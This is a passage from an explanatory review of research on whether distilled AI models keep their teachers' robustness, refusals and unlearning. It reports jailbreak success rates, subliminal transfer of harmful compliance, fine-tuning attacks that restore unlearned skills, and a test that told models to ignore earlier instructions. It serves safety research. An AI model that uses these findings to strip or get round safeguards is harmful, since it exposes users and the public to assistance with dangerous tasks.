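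The fourth row complicates this explanation. The Qwen3 student also learned from DeepSeek-R1 and faced the same limits, yet it scored almost as well as DeepSeek-R1 on the adversarial questions and slightly better on the restyled texts. If space was the problem, this student must have used less of it or more reliably finished reasoning. Counting the unfinished responses would help to test this explanation, as would running the Llama student on the unaltered questions. If the Llama student also scored 3 there, it has lost the ability to do this kind of test, which is a serious fault but not a loss of robustness.

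### Does missing on-policy training explain it?

Deniz and colleagues blame the lack of an on-policy stage. They argue that the off-policy loss, −ln p(y|x), where y is the teacher's text for prompt x, pushes the probability of that text towards 1, so the entropy of the student's predictions falls towards zero. The boundaries between the student's answers then become so steep that a small change to the input can change the answer. On-policy training would correct this, but in their account it requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, so developers of R1-style students leave it out.

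The first step is not generally true. With enough samples, the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher's probabilities, as the cross-entropy formula at the start showed. If a teacher answers "yes" 80% of the time, a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.93. Entropy can still collapse if a student trains on only one response per prompt until it has memorised them, but that is overfitting, which developers could measure directly.

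Low entropy doesn't imply fragility either. Multiplying all of a model's raw token scores by ten makes its probabilities much sharper but leaves the most probable token the same. At a temperature of 0, the model would write the same text and get the same score on altered inputs. That score can change only if training moves the boundaries between answers, and entropy doesn't show where those boundaries are.

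Deniz and colleagues say that R1-style students have no on-policy stage. If that is true of the Qwen3 student, it is also a counterexample. On-policy training doesn't require a shared vocabulary either. The recovery controller in Wu and colleagues' study learned from text that the teacher wrote in response to the student's own requests.

Deniz and colleagues offer some evidence from comparing the models' internal states on 50 adversarial prompts. They measured the cosine similarity between each distilled model's last-layer state at the end of the prompt and the original model's. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

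| Original model | R1 student | IDA student |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.07 | 0.53 |

IDA, the method behind the Cogito models, includes on-policy correction, according to Deniz and colleagues. The IDA version of the Qwen model did better on the adversarial questions than the original, while the IDA version of the Llama model did moderately worse.

These similarities show that R1 distillation changed the models much more than IDA did, but they don't measure entropy or sensitivity to small changes. At the end of a prompt, an ordinary model may be about to write a label and an R1 student about to start reasoning, so their internal states would differ even if they were equally robust. A more informative test would give the same model the original and altered versions of a sentence and measure how far its internal state moves. The R1 and IDA students also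 differ in their teachers and data, so the on-policy stage is only one possible reason for the different results.

### Altered mathematics problems

Developers mostly advertise student reasoning models by their mathematics scores, so altered mathematics problems are a natural test. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American school competition. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for models with openly available weights.

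All the models remained fairly accurate when the benchmark replaced words with others of similar meaning, but unusual layouts caused more trouble. When the text of a problem ran up and down the page in a snake pattern, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and that of Qwen3, an open model, fell to about 1%. Working out the reading order is a separate task from solving the problem, so this failure doesn't show that the model's mathematics is fragile. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the models come from different companies and differ in size and training.

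*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) comes closer by comparing models within the Qwen3 family. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models by distillation. The researchers removed words such as "wait" from the models' reasoning without changing the questions. The largest model's accuracy held up on three sets of competition problems, while the distilled models lost accuracy, and lost more on the harder sets.

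The researchers conclude that distilled models depend more on these words, which often come just before a model checks its work. This would make sense if a distilled model had learned to check its work only after writing the phrase its teacher used. But the model trained by reinforcement learning is more than twice the size of any distilled model, and a larger model might do better regardless of how it was trained. A fair test would distil one copy of a pretrained model, train another copy by reinforcement learning until their scores on the unaltered problems match, and then compare the two on altered problems.

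Distillation can also be part of a training method that improves robustness. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) trained language models to check mathematical solutions step by step, sometimes using distilled explanations. On altered solutions, the best method raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at locating errors from 14% to 82%. The value of the explanations varied between models and seemed to depend on whether the style of the explanations suited the student's own reasoning.

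Much of the gain probably came from training on both valid and flawed alterations of solutions. As in code testing, the balance between the two matters because a checker can accept every valid rewording by accepting everything, so it also has to learn to reject subtle mistakes.

### Pruning and quantisation

Quantisation and pruning also shrink models. Quantisation stores the teacher's own weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of them. Awal and colleagues tested only distilled students, so their results don't show whether either method would have preserved more robustness.

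Quantisation may stay closer to the teacher on unfamiliar inputs than a trained student does, because it only rounds the teacher's weights. The earlier student of y = |x|, trained only between −1 and 1, gave 0 at x = 2 instead of 2. If rounding changed the teacher's slope by 1%, the copy would give 2.02. It would be slightly wrong within the familiar interval but much closer than the student outside it. In a deep network, however, rounding errors can build up from layer to layer, and the copy would keep any weaknesses the teacher had. Awal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which quantisation left accuracy intact but distorted the models' confidence.

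The methods don't cover the same range of sizes either. CodeBERT stores each weight in about 32 bits, so four-bit weights would shrink it from 476 MB to about 60 MB, and one-bit weights to about 15 MB. Quantisation alone can't reach the 3 MB of Compressor's student, which would require a fifth of a bit per weight. If a 60 MB quantised copy were more robust than a 3 MB distilled one, size alone might explain the difference, so a fair comparison would also need a distilled student of about 60 MB.

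## Do refusals and other safeguards survive copying?

A student model can learn to refuse from its teacher, but one trained on the teacher's ordinary answers sees almost no refusals. Some students have become less safe even when trained on the teacher's refusals. Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, don't pass to the student.

### What harmless answers leave out

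Suppose two teacher models give identical answers to every harmless question, but the first refuses every harmful request and the second helps with all of them. If developers record only the answers to harmless questions, they get the same data from both teachers, and no training method can recover the difference. This is the coverage problem again. The data contains no harmful requests, so how a student trained on it responds to them depends on its starting weights and the side effects of training.

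A few stray refusals in the data would do little to teach the student to refuse. Suppose that 100 of a million recorded answers are refusals, always in the same words, and that the student gives those words a probability of only 1%. Its average loss per answer is then higher than a perfect copy's by 0.0001 × ln 100, or about 0.0005, which is tiny compared with the effect of ordinary differences in wording. The 100 refusals also wouldn't show which similar requests the teacher would answer. A teacher that refuses to write a computer virus may still explain to a technician how one works, and a student needs examples of both responses to learn the difference. Someone who collects answers for their technical content also has little reason to keep refusals.

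Copying a model does not copy the classifier that screens its answers, because the classifier is a separate program. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and a classifier blocks 90% of the resulting answers, so that only 0.5% of the requests succeed. Without the classifier, a student that copies the model perfectly would let 5% succeed, ten times as many. Developers could train the student to write the notice that users see when the classifier blocks an answer, but that only adds another refusal to the model. A separate classifier can still catch a harmful answer when the model fails to refuse.

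### Training on the refusals themselves

If missing refusals are the problem, an obvious remedy is to record many of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini, the teacher, about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, all designed to draw out harmful responses, and fine-tuned three open models on its answers. These students had already received safety training from their own developers.

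The test used 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. The jailbreak success rate is the share of these prompts whose answers GPT-4o judged unsafe. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. The table gives the students' rates in percent, with their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Simple" refers to a later run that used only the teacher's plainest refusals.

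| Student | Jailbreaks: before | All answers | Simple | Mathematics: before | All answers | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Learning from a safer model made Gemma four times as likely to give an unsafe answer. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when training adjusted all its weights, so LoRA wasn't the cause. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, got worse by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

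Some of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers came from Swahili, where the original model had seemed safe partly because it could hardly write the language. Before distillation, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, meaning that they were irrelevant or didn't form a natural sentence. After distillation, that share was about ten percentage points lower, and the share of unsafe answers was higher by about the same amount.

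Zhang and colleagues suggest that several causes compound each other. Their best-supported explanation concerns the teacher's answers, 57% of which another model classed as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers. Boundary answers engage with a sensitive subject but stop short of harm, as in discussions of controversial history or careful replies within a role-play. A student could learn from them to engage with sensitive prompts without learning where to stop.

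The run on simple refusals tested this. Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start, and Gemma's increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. This training set was also smaller, which could have limited the damage by itself, but less training alone wouldn't have made Llama and Qwen safer.

The researchers mainly attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a network learned earlier, and cite the drop in mathematics scores as evidence. But those scores fell about as far with the simple refusals, while the safety of two students improved. Whatever harmed the students' mathematics therefore can't explain the whole loss of safety. The remaining suggestion is that distillation magnified the teacher's own 3.1% lapse rate. This is still a guess, and testing it would require several teachers with different lapse rates.

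Giving the student more information about the teacher might not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues cite a concurrent paper, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, in which students trained to match a teacher's probabilities lost even more safety than students trained on its text.

### Students of a reasoning model

Most developers who distil a model want its skills rather than its refusals. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested the results by comparing four students of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families. The instruction-tuned models had learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but had no special training in reasoning. The table gives averages in percent.

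| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 20 |
| Toxicity score, ordinary instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity score, instructed to avoid toxicity | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Answers with stereotypes, ordinary instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgements on short scenarios | 59.1 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to judge those scenarios | 0.5 | 32.0 |
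| Refusals on questions about events after training | 24.5 | 8.2 |
| Private details leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 49.7 |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 5.1 |

The students did about as well on toxicity and much better on privacy, but worse on most other measures. They refused far fewer harmful requests and far more harmless ones about everyday morality, and a single overall refusal rate could have hidden both changes.

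*DeepSeek-R1* reports that students of these four sizes started from base models, which had not been through instruction tuning, although Kini and colleagues describe distillation as one way of converting an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model. The table is therefore not a before-and-after comparison. Training on reasoning traces was a poor substitute for safety training, but it didn't erase the refusals in the middle column, because these students never had them. The table also leaves out the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show which faults the students inherited. If the teacher also leaks few private details, for example, the students' better privacy scores may have been copied from it.

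Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign of such problems, but it is a rough one. On prompts that test for toxicity, the smallest distilled student had a divergence of 357, slightly above the 346 of a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. Average toxicity, however, was 20% for the distilled students and 31% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. This comparison is loose because the averages include larger models. Divergence also doesn't distinguish improvements from harms, since a student that leaks fewer private details has also drifted from the baseline.

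### How harmless text can carry a trait

The two teachers at the start of this section gave identical answers to harmless questions. Real teachers that differ in their refusals will usually also differ slightly in their other answers, and those differences make subliminal learning possible. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and found it when the teacher and student shared a base model.

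A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the shared starting point matters. Let its score on harmless questions be a + b and its willingness to help with harmful requests be b. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Someone then raises the teacher's b to 1, which makes it more willing to help with harmful requests and also raises its score on harmless questions to 1. The student trains only on that score. Gradient descent raises the student's two weights equally until they add up to 1, so it ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. It now matches the teacher on harmless questions and has half of the teacher's willingness to help with harmful requests. If the student were built differently, so that its willingness depended on a − b, the same training would leave its willingness at 0.

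For larger models, let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The outputs then differ by about JΔ. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the training inputs are about. This argument covers only small steps from a shared starting point, and moving closer to the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

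Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much willingness to comply with harmful requests passes this way. They weakened the refusals of two 7-billion-parameter teachers to several degrees and had each version answer the same harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000. A student with the original weights then trained on each version's answers, and a control student trained on the unaltered teacher's. The transfer ratio is

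τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate)

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests with which the model complied.

| Strength of alteration | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | τ, Llama 2 | τ, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
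| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The strongest alteration gives τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen. Llama's student barely changed until its teacher complied with nearly every request. With only 100 test requests, the smaller differences, such as Qwen's 12 against the control's 6, could be due to chance, but the larger ones are too big for that.

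The control student rules out the explanation that fine-tuning on any harmless data would have weakened refusals this much. It doesn't show how the trait passes from teacher to student. A teacher that has lost its refusals may also leave warnings out of harmless answers or agree with users more readily, and a student could learn that from the visible text. Konig and colleagues recommend altering teachers in random ways to check that the effect depends on refusals rather than on any disturbance. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled. All the students used a form of LoRA, and the effect may depend on that.

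These students learned to refuse less. The same mechanism could in principle teach a student to refuse more, but this experiment didn't test that, and the effect would still depend on the student and teacher having related starting weights. A company that copies a rival's closed model normally starts from a different model, so it shouldn't expect training on the rival's harmless answers to transfer the rival's refusals too.

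### Building an instruction into the weights

A safeguard can also be just an instruction in the prompt, and distillation can make this kind of safeguard more robust than the original. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) started with a 3-billion-parameter language model that had knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The teacher was the same model with an added instruction to behave as if it had never heard of them. The student received no instruction. It was trained on 100 questions about the books and 100 general ones to match the teacher's raw scores for the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens.

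The researchers then told each model to ignore any earlier instructions. The table shows how closely the models' answers to 500 questions about the books matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With the counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no instruction | 39.99 | 40.59 |
| Teacher, with instruction | 4.52 | 37.62 |
| Student | 5.98 | 7.27 |

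The counter-instruction restored 93% of what the teacher's instruction had suppressed, but only 4% of what the student had lost. The student did slightly worse than its teacher before the counter-instruction and far better after it, because the student's prompt contained no instruction to cancel. The test shows that the safeguard moved into the weights, but an attack designed for that kind of safeguard would be a harder test.

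The student kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 61%, though its score on a set of unrelated questions fell from 84 to 78. The method also worked on more dangerous material, reducing a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 29%. Guessing would give about 25%.

DUET depended heavily on copying the teacher's token scores. When Zhong and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same model on written refusals, its Harry Potter score fell only from 40 to 38. By contrast, *To Distill or Not to Distill* found that matching probabilities damages safety more than training on text does. But the two papers have different aims. DUET's teacher and student are the same model apart from one instruction, so the differences between their token scores come almost entirely from the behaviour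 the developers want to copy. A student copying an unrelated teacher also has to learn many other differences.

The teacher also had to refuse selectively. When told to refuse every question, it produced a student that remembered more about Harry Potter (26) and did much worse on unrelated questions (51). Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or just doesn't show it, and further training might bring it back.

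### Claims about unauthorised copies

Zhong and colleagues wanted the safeguard to pass to the student, but AI companies worry about copiers who don't want that. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting its models' outputs to train their own models, and warned that unauthorised copies gain capabilities without safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, makes the same argument, giving the example of a copy that helps with cyberattacks that the original would have refused to assist or its other safeguards would have blocked. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic and OpenAI belong, goes further. It states, without citing any measurement, that copies keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of the original's safety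 training.

The companies have figures, but none that measure whether safeguards survive copying. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's count of more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be attempted distillation. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That internal test measures how well OpenAI protects the reasoning, not how a copy behaves.

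OpenAI's transfer experiment comes closer to the question. Every student started from the same pretrained model. In the baseline condition, students trained on what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries, and the teacher's use of tools. In the other condition, they had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. The advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning, when the students could use more computation to answer. The article does not give the size of the advantage.

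This result supports the claim that reasoning traces carry useful skill. Both groups learned from the teacher, so the difference between them measures what the traces add to summaries, not what distillation contributes overall. A higher cybersecurity score also doesn't show whether a student refuses harmful requests. Measuring that would require comparing how often the distilled students comply with such requests and how often the same pretrained model does when trained without the teacher. It would also require measuring the teacher's compliance rate with and without its classifiers.

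| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Rivals collect outputs on a large scale | Anthropic's own count |
| Exact reasoning traces pass on more cyber skill than summaries | OpenAI's internal experiment |
| Copies lack the original's classifiers | Follows from how classifiers work |
| Copies learn few of the original's refusals | Asserted; plausible when the recorded answers are harmless |

The DeepSeek students are the closest thing to a public test of the last claim, and their low refusal rate is consistent with it. But DeepSeek distilled its own model, and Kini and colleagues did not measure that model's refusal rate.

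Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. According to Toner, the copiers meant to compete directly with the American companies' products, and all three companies that reported such activity (Google is the third) considered it a breach of their terms of service. OpenAI presents the safety risk as separate from concerns about intellectual property, but measures against copying would also protect its revenue. The claim may still be true, but the companies' commercial interest is a good reason to want outside measurements.

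Even if safeguards don't survive copying, saying so can exaggerate how much danger copying adds. A company that trains a model entirely on its own data doesn't get Anthropic's refusals or OpenAI's classifiers either. Both that company and a copier have to build their own safeguards, and the copier may or may not do so. Copying adds to the risk mainly by giving the copier a more capable model sooner or more cheaply than it could have managed alone.

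## Does a copy resist later fine-tuning as well as its original?

How well a copy resists later fine-tuning depends largely on the weights it started from, which its outputs don't reveal. A copy trained from random weights can resist about as well as the original, or better if the original still contains a suppressed skill. A copy that starts from a model with an unwanted skill can quickly regain that skill when fine-tuned, even after learning to match an original that never had it.

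### Identical outputs, different gradients

Fine-tuning works through gradients, which depend on a model's weights as well as its outputs. Suppose a model's score on a task is s = uv, where the weight v stands for what the model has learned about the task and the weight u for how much of that reaches the output. A suppressed model, which was trained to stop using the skill, has v = 5 and u = 0. A model that never learned the task has v = 0.1 and u = 0, so both models score 0.

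Someone then fine-tunes both models towards a score of 1 by gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − s)². With a learning rate η of 0.01, each step makes these changes:

change in u = η(1 − s)v

change in v = η(1 − s)u

| | Suppressed model | Model that never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Score after one step | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Steps to reach 0.9 | about 8 | about 410 |

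Nobody could have predicted this difference by comparing the two models' outputs. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the same problem in real networks. They say that fine-tuning rarely removes an ability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over it, so a little more training can bring the ability back.

Whether a trained behavior survives fine-tuning also depends on the content of the fine-tuning data. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, each weight's gradient has that weight's input as a factor, so the weight doesn't change if the fine-tuning text never activates that input. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, use this to explain why some attempts at unlearning (training a finished model to lose a skill or some knowledge) last longer than others. A change to weights whose inputs are activated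 mainly by the unwanted material can survive fine-tuning on other text, but is less likely to survive fine-tuning on the unwanted material itself.

Earlier work had suggested that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights have moved from the original's. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning 30 unlearned models on a mixture of forgotten and retained text. The distance moved had a correlation of −0.36 with the amount of forgotten text that came back. A score for whether the changes fell on the weights most used for the unwanted material correlated much more strongly, at −0.78. Excluding the models made with the researchers' own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74.

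### Two close copies of one teacher

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights directly, by giving two students the same teacher. In their language experiment, all the models had 100 million parameters and the unwanted skill was Korean:

1. They trained an original model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean.
2. They trained a teacher with the same architecture on 1 billion tokens of English only.
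3. They trained two students to match the teacher's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started as the original model and the other from random weights.
4. They fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at each step.

Both students' divergence from the teacher fell towards zero in step 3. In step 4, the student that had started as the original model relearned Korean much faster than the teacher, while the student that had started from random weights relearned it at about the teacher's speed. An arithmetic experiment with 300-million-parameter models showed the same pattern, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills. The gap appeared whichever learning rate the attacker used.

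The students had trained on the teacher's responses to Korean text as well as English, so poor coverage can't explain the result. In the two-weight example, the original model can match the teacher by setting u to 0, and the imitation loss then doesn't require it to reduce v. A student with random initial weights starts without a large v, and the teacher's outputs don't help it develop one.

### When the copy is more robust than its teacher

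Developers rarely have a teacher that never saw the unwanted material, because producing one means filtering all the pretraining data and training again. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the original model and used the result as the teacher. MaxEnt, one of the three unlearning methods they tried, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text while preserving its performance on other text. MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

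Unlearned models of this kind quickly regained the skill when fine-tuned. But when Lee and colleagues distilled them into students with random starting weights, the students relearned it much more slowly than their teachers. Some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

The method works because the teacher's outputs contain little of the suppressed skill. After MaxEnt, the language teacher's average loss on Korean was 12.4, close to the loss of about 12.5 from guessing evenly among the tokenizer's roughly 256,000 tokens. A student can't learn much Korean from those outputs, even though the teacher's weights still hold the skill.

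Copying helps less, however, when the teacher's unlearning is poor. A method called RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on unwanted text, left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. The student still resisted relearning better than this teacher did, but the improvement was smaller than with other unlearning methods.

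A copy trained from random weights can also lose properties that developers want to keep. For example, the copied Picbreeder networks lacked the originals' resistance to forgetting.

### Damaging and repairing the model

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

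student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how far the student moves away from the teacher. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. If one of the teacher's weights is 0.50 and the random value is 0.20, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the student's weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weights, which is consistent with the experiments, where α mattered much more than β.

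The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger α makes the student more resistant to relearning, but its performance takes longer to recover. In the language experiment, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic experiment needed about 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and a distillation step takes roughly a third more computation than an ordinary one when the teacher is as large as the student, because the teacher has to process the text too. Counting this extra computation makes the saving over retraining smaller.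 If developers already plan to distil a new model from scratch, unlearning the teacher first adds little computation.

The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge tested by WMDP, a benchmark on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. They then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning each unlearned model on several data mixtures at a range of learning rates. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model lost an average of 4.9 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Other unlearning methods balanced general knowledge and resistance to relearning about as well.

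They could use only mild damage, because Gemma didn't recover from more. The table shows its MMLU accuracy after repair, with β = 0.

| α | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Guessing gives 25%, so the model damaged at α = 0.6 had not recovered at all. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They repaired Gemma on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google used to pretrain it. In the small language experiment, recovery from α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They expect AI companies to have enough data and computing power for this, but the experiments don't show that the method would work at that scale.

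### Teachers with safeguards from pretraining

Developers usually wait until after pretraining to train a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even on harmless data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put the safety training into pretraining instead. They had language models score web documents for risk and rewrite moderately unsafe ones with explanations of the danger. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational articles about why such requests are harmful. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe passages.

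The table shows the attack success rate of their 1.7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1 |
| With moral education as well | 20.0 |
| With warning tags as well | about 8 |

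Removing unsafe text without replacing it made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. According to their review of earlier work, a few hundred steps or fewer were enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

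In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student could acquire this resistance from a safety-pretrained teacher without repeating the pretraining. Their teacher was SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released. The main student was SmolLM2, an openly available model of the same size with standard pretraining. The loss weighted imitation of the teacher at 0.7 and ordinary training on instructions and refusals at 0.3.

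The table shows average attack success on four sets of harmful requests, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K. The last column gives average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks before that fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
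| On-policy student of a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Off-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| On-policy student of the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Before fine-tuning, SafeLM's off-policy and on-policy students both complied with almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the off-policy student complied about three times as often as the on-policy one, and slightly more often than a model with no teacher. The on-policy student kept much of the teacher's resistance, though its attack success rate rose by 5.00 points, compared with 0.64 for the teacher. It had the lowest attack success rate of any student on each of the four sets.

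The teacher scored a suspiciously low 26.6% on MMLU, little better than guessing, so it may look safe because it can't write useful answers to harmful requests. That can't be the whole explanation for its apparent safety, because it gave many unsafe answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Maini and colleagues reported no loss of ordinary performance from safety pretraining. They compared their model with others they had trained on raw web text, whereas Shang and colleagues compared it with the released SmolLM2. The two findings may be compatible if SmolLM2 had better or longer training.

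### What the on-policy result establishes

The student of the teacher with ordinary safety training also learned on-policy and looked safe before fine-tuning, but its attack success rose to 15.82% afterward. On-policy training alone was therefore not enough to make a student resist fine-tuning, and something about SafeLM's outputs made a difference. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the refusal experiments, so they don't show whether this holds for others.

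The comparison between SafeLM's two students is harder to interpret because they were trained with different losses as well as on different text. The on-policy student learned from its own text and minimised the reverse KL divergence, computed over its 16 most probable tokens. The off-policy student learned from the teacher's text and minimised the forward KL divergence. Reverse KL is good at removing behaviour the teacher wouldn't show, so it could help suppress harmful answers whichever model wrote the text. Training two more students, one on its own text with forward KL and one on the teacher's text with reverse KL, would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text.

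Shang and colleagues offer some evidence that it matters whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. They looked at places where the original SmolLM2 had written harmful words in reply to harmful prompts, and measured how training changed the probability of those words. On-policy distillation lowered it much more than off-policy distillation did. A teacher's own text would seldom contain such places, so an off-policy student gets little training on them. However, their graph shows only five words, chosen because both the on-policy student and the safety-pretrained model strongly suppressed them, which favours the on-policy student.

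The resistance that remained after fine-tuning came partly from the ordinary training on instructions and refusals, not only from imitating SafeLM. Without that ordinary training, attack success against a 3-billion-parameter Llama student rose by 13.49 points instead of 9.87, and the student's ordinary accuracy was 47.4% instead of 51.1%.

### Students from another family

Llama models split text into tokens differently than SafeLM does, so the student and teacher don't make predictions at the same points. For example, SafeLM's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". A method called GOLD groups the tokens that cover the same piece of text and multiplies the probabilities within each group before comparing the models.

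| Student | Training | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55 | 18.74 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | On-policy with GOLD | 1.70 | 11.57 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | On-policy with ULD | 1.05 | 23.58 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47 | 16.66 |
| Llama 3, 8B | On-policy with GOLD | 0.44 | 11.86 |

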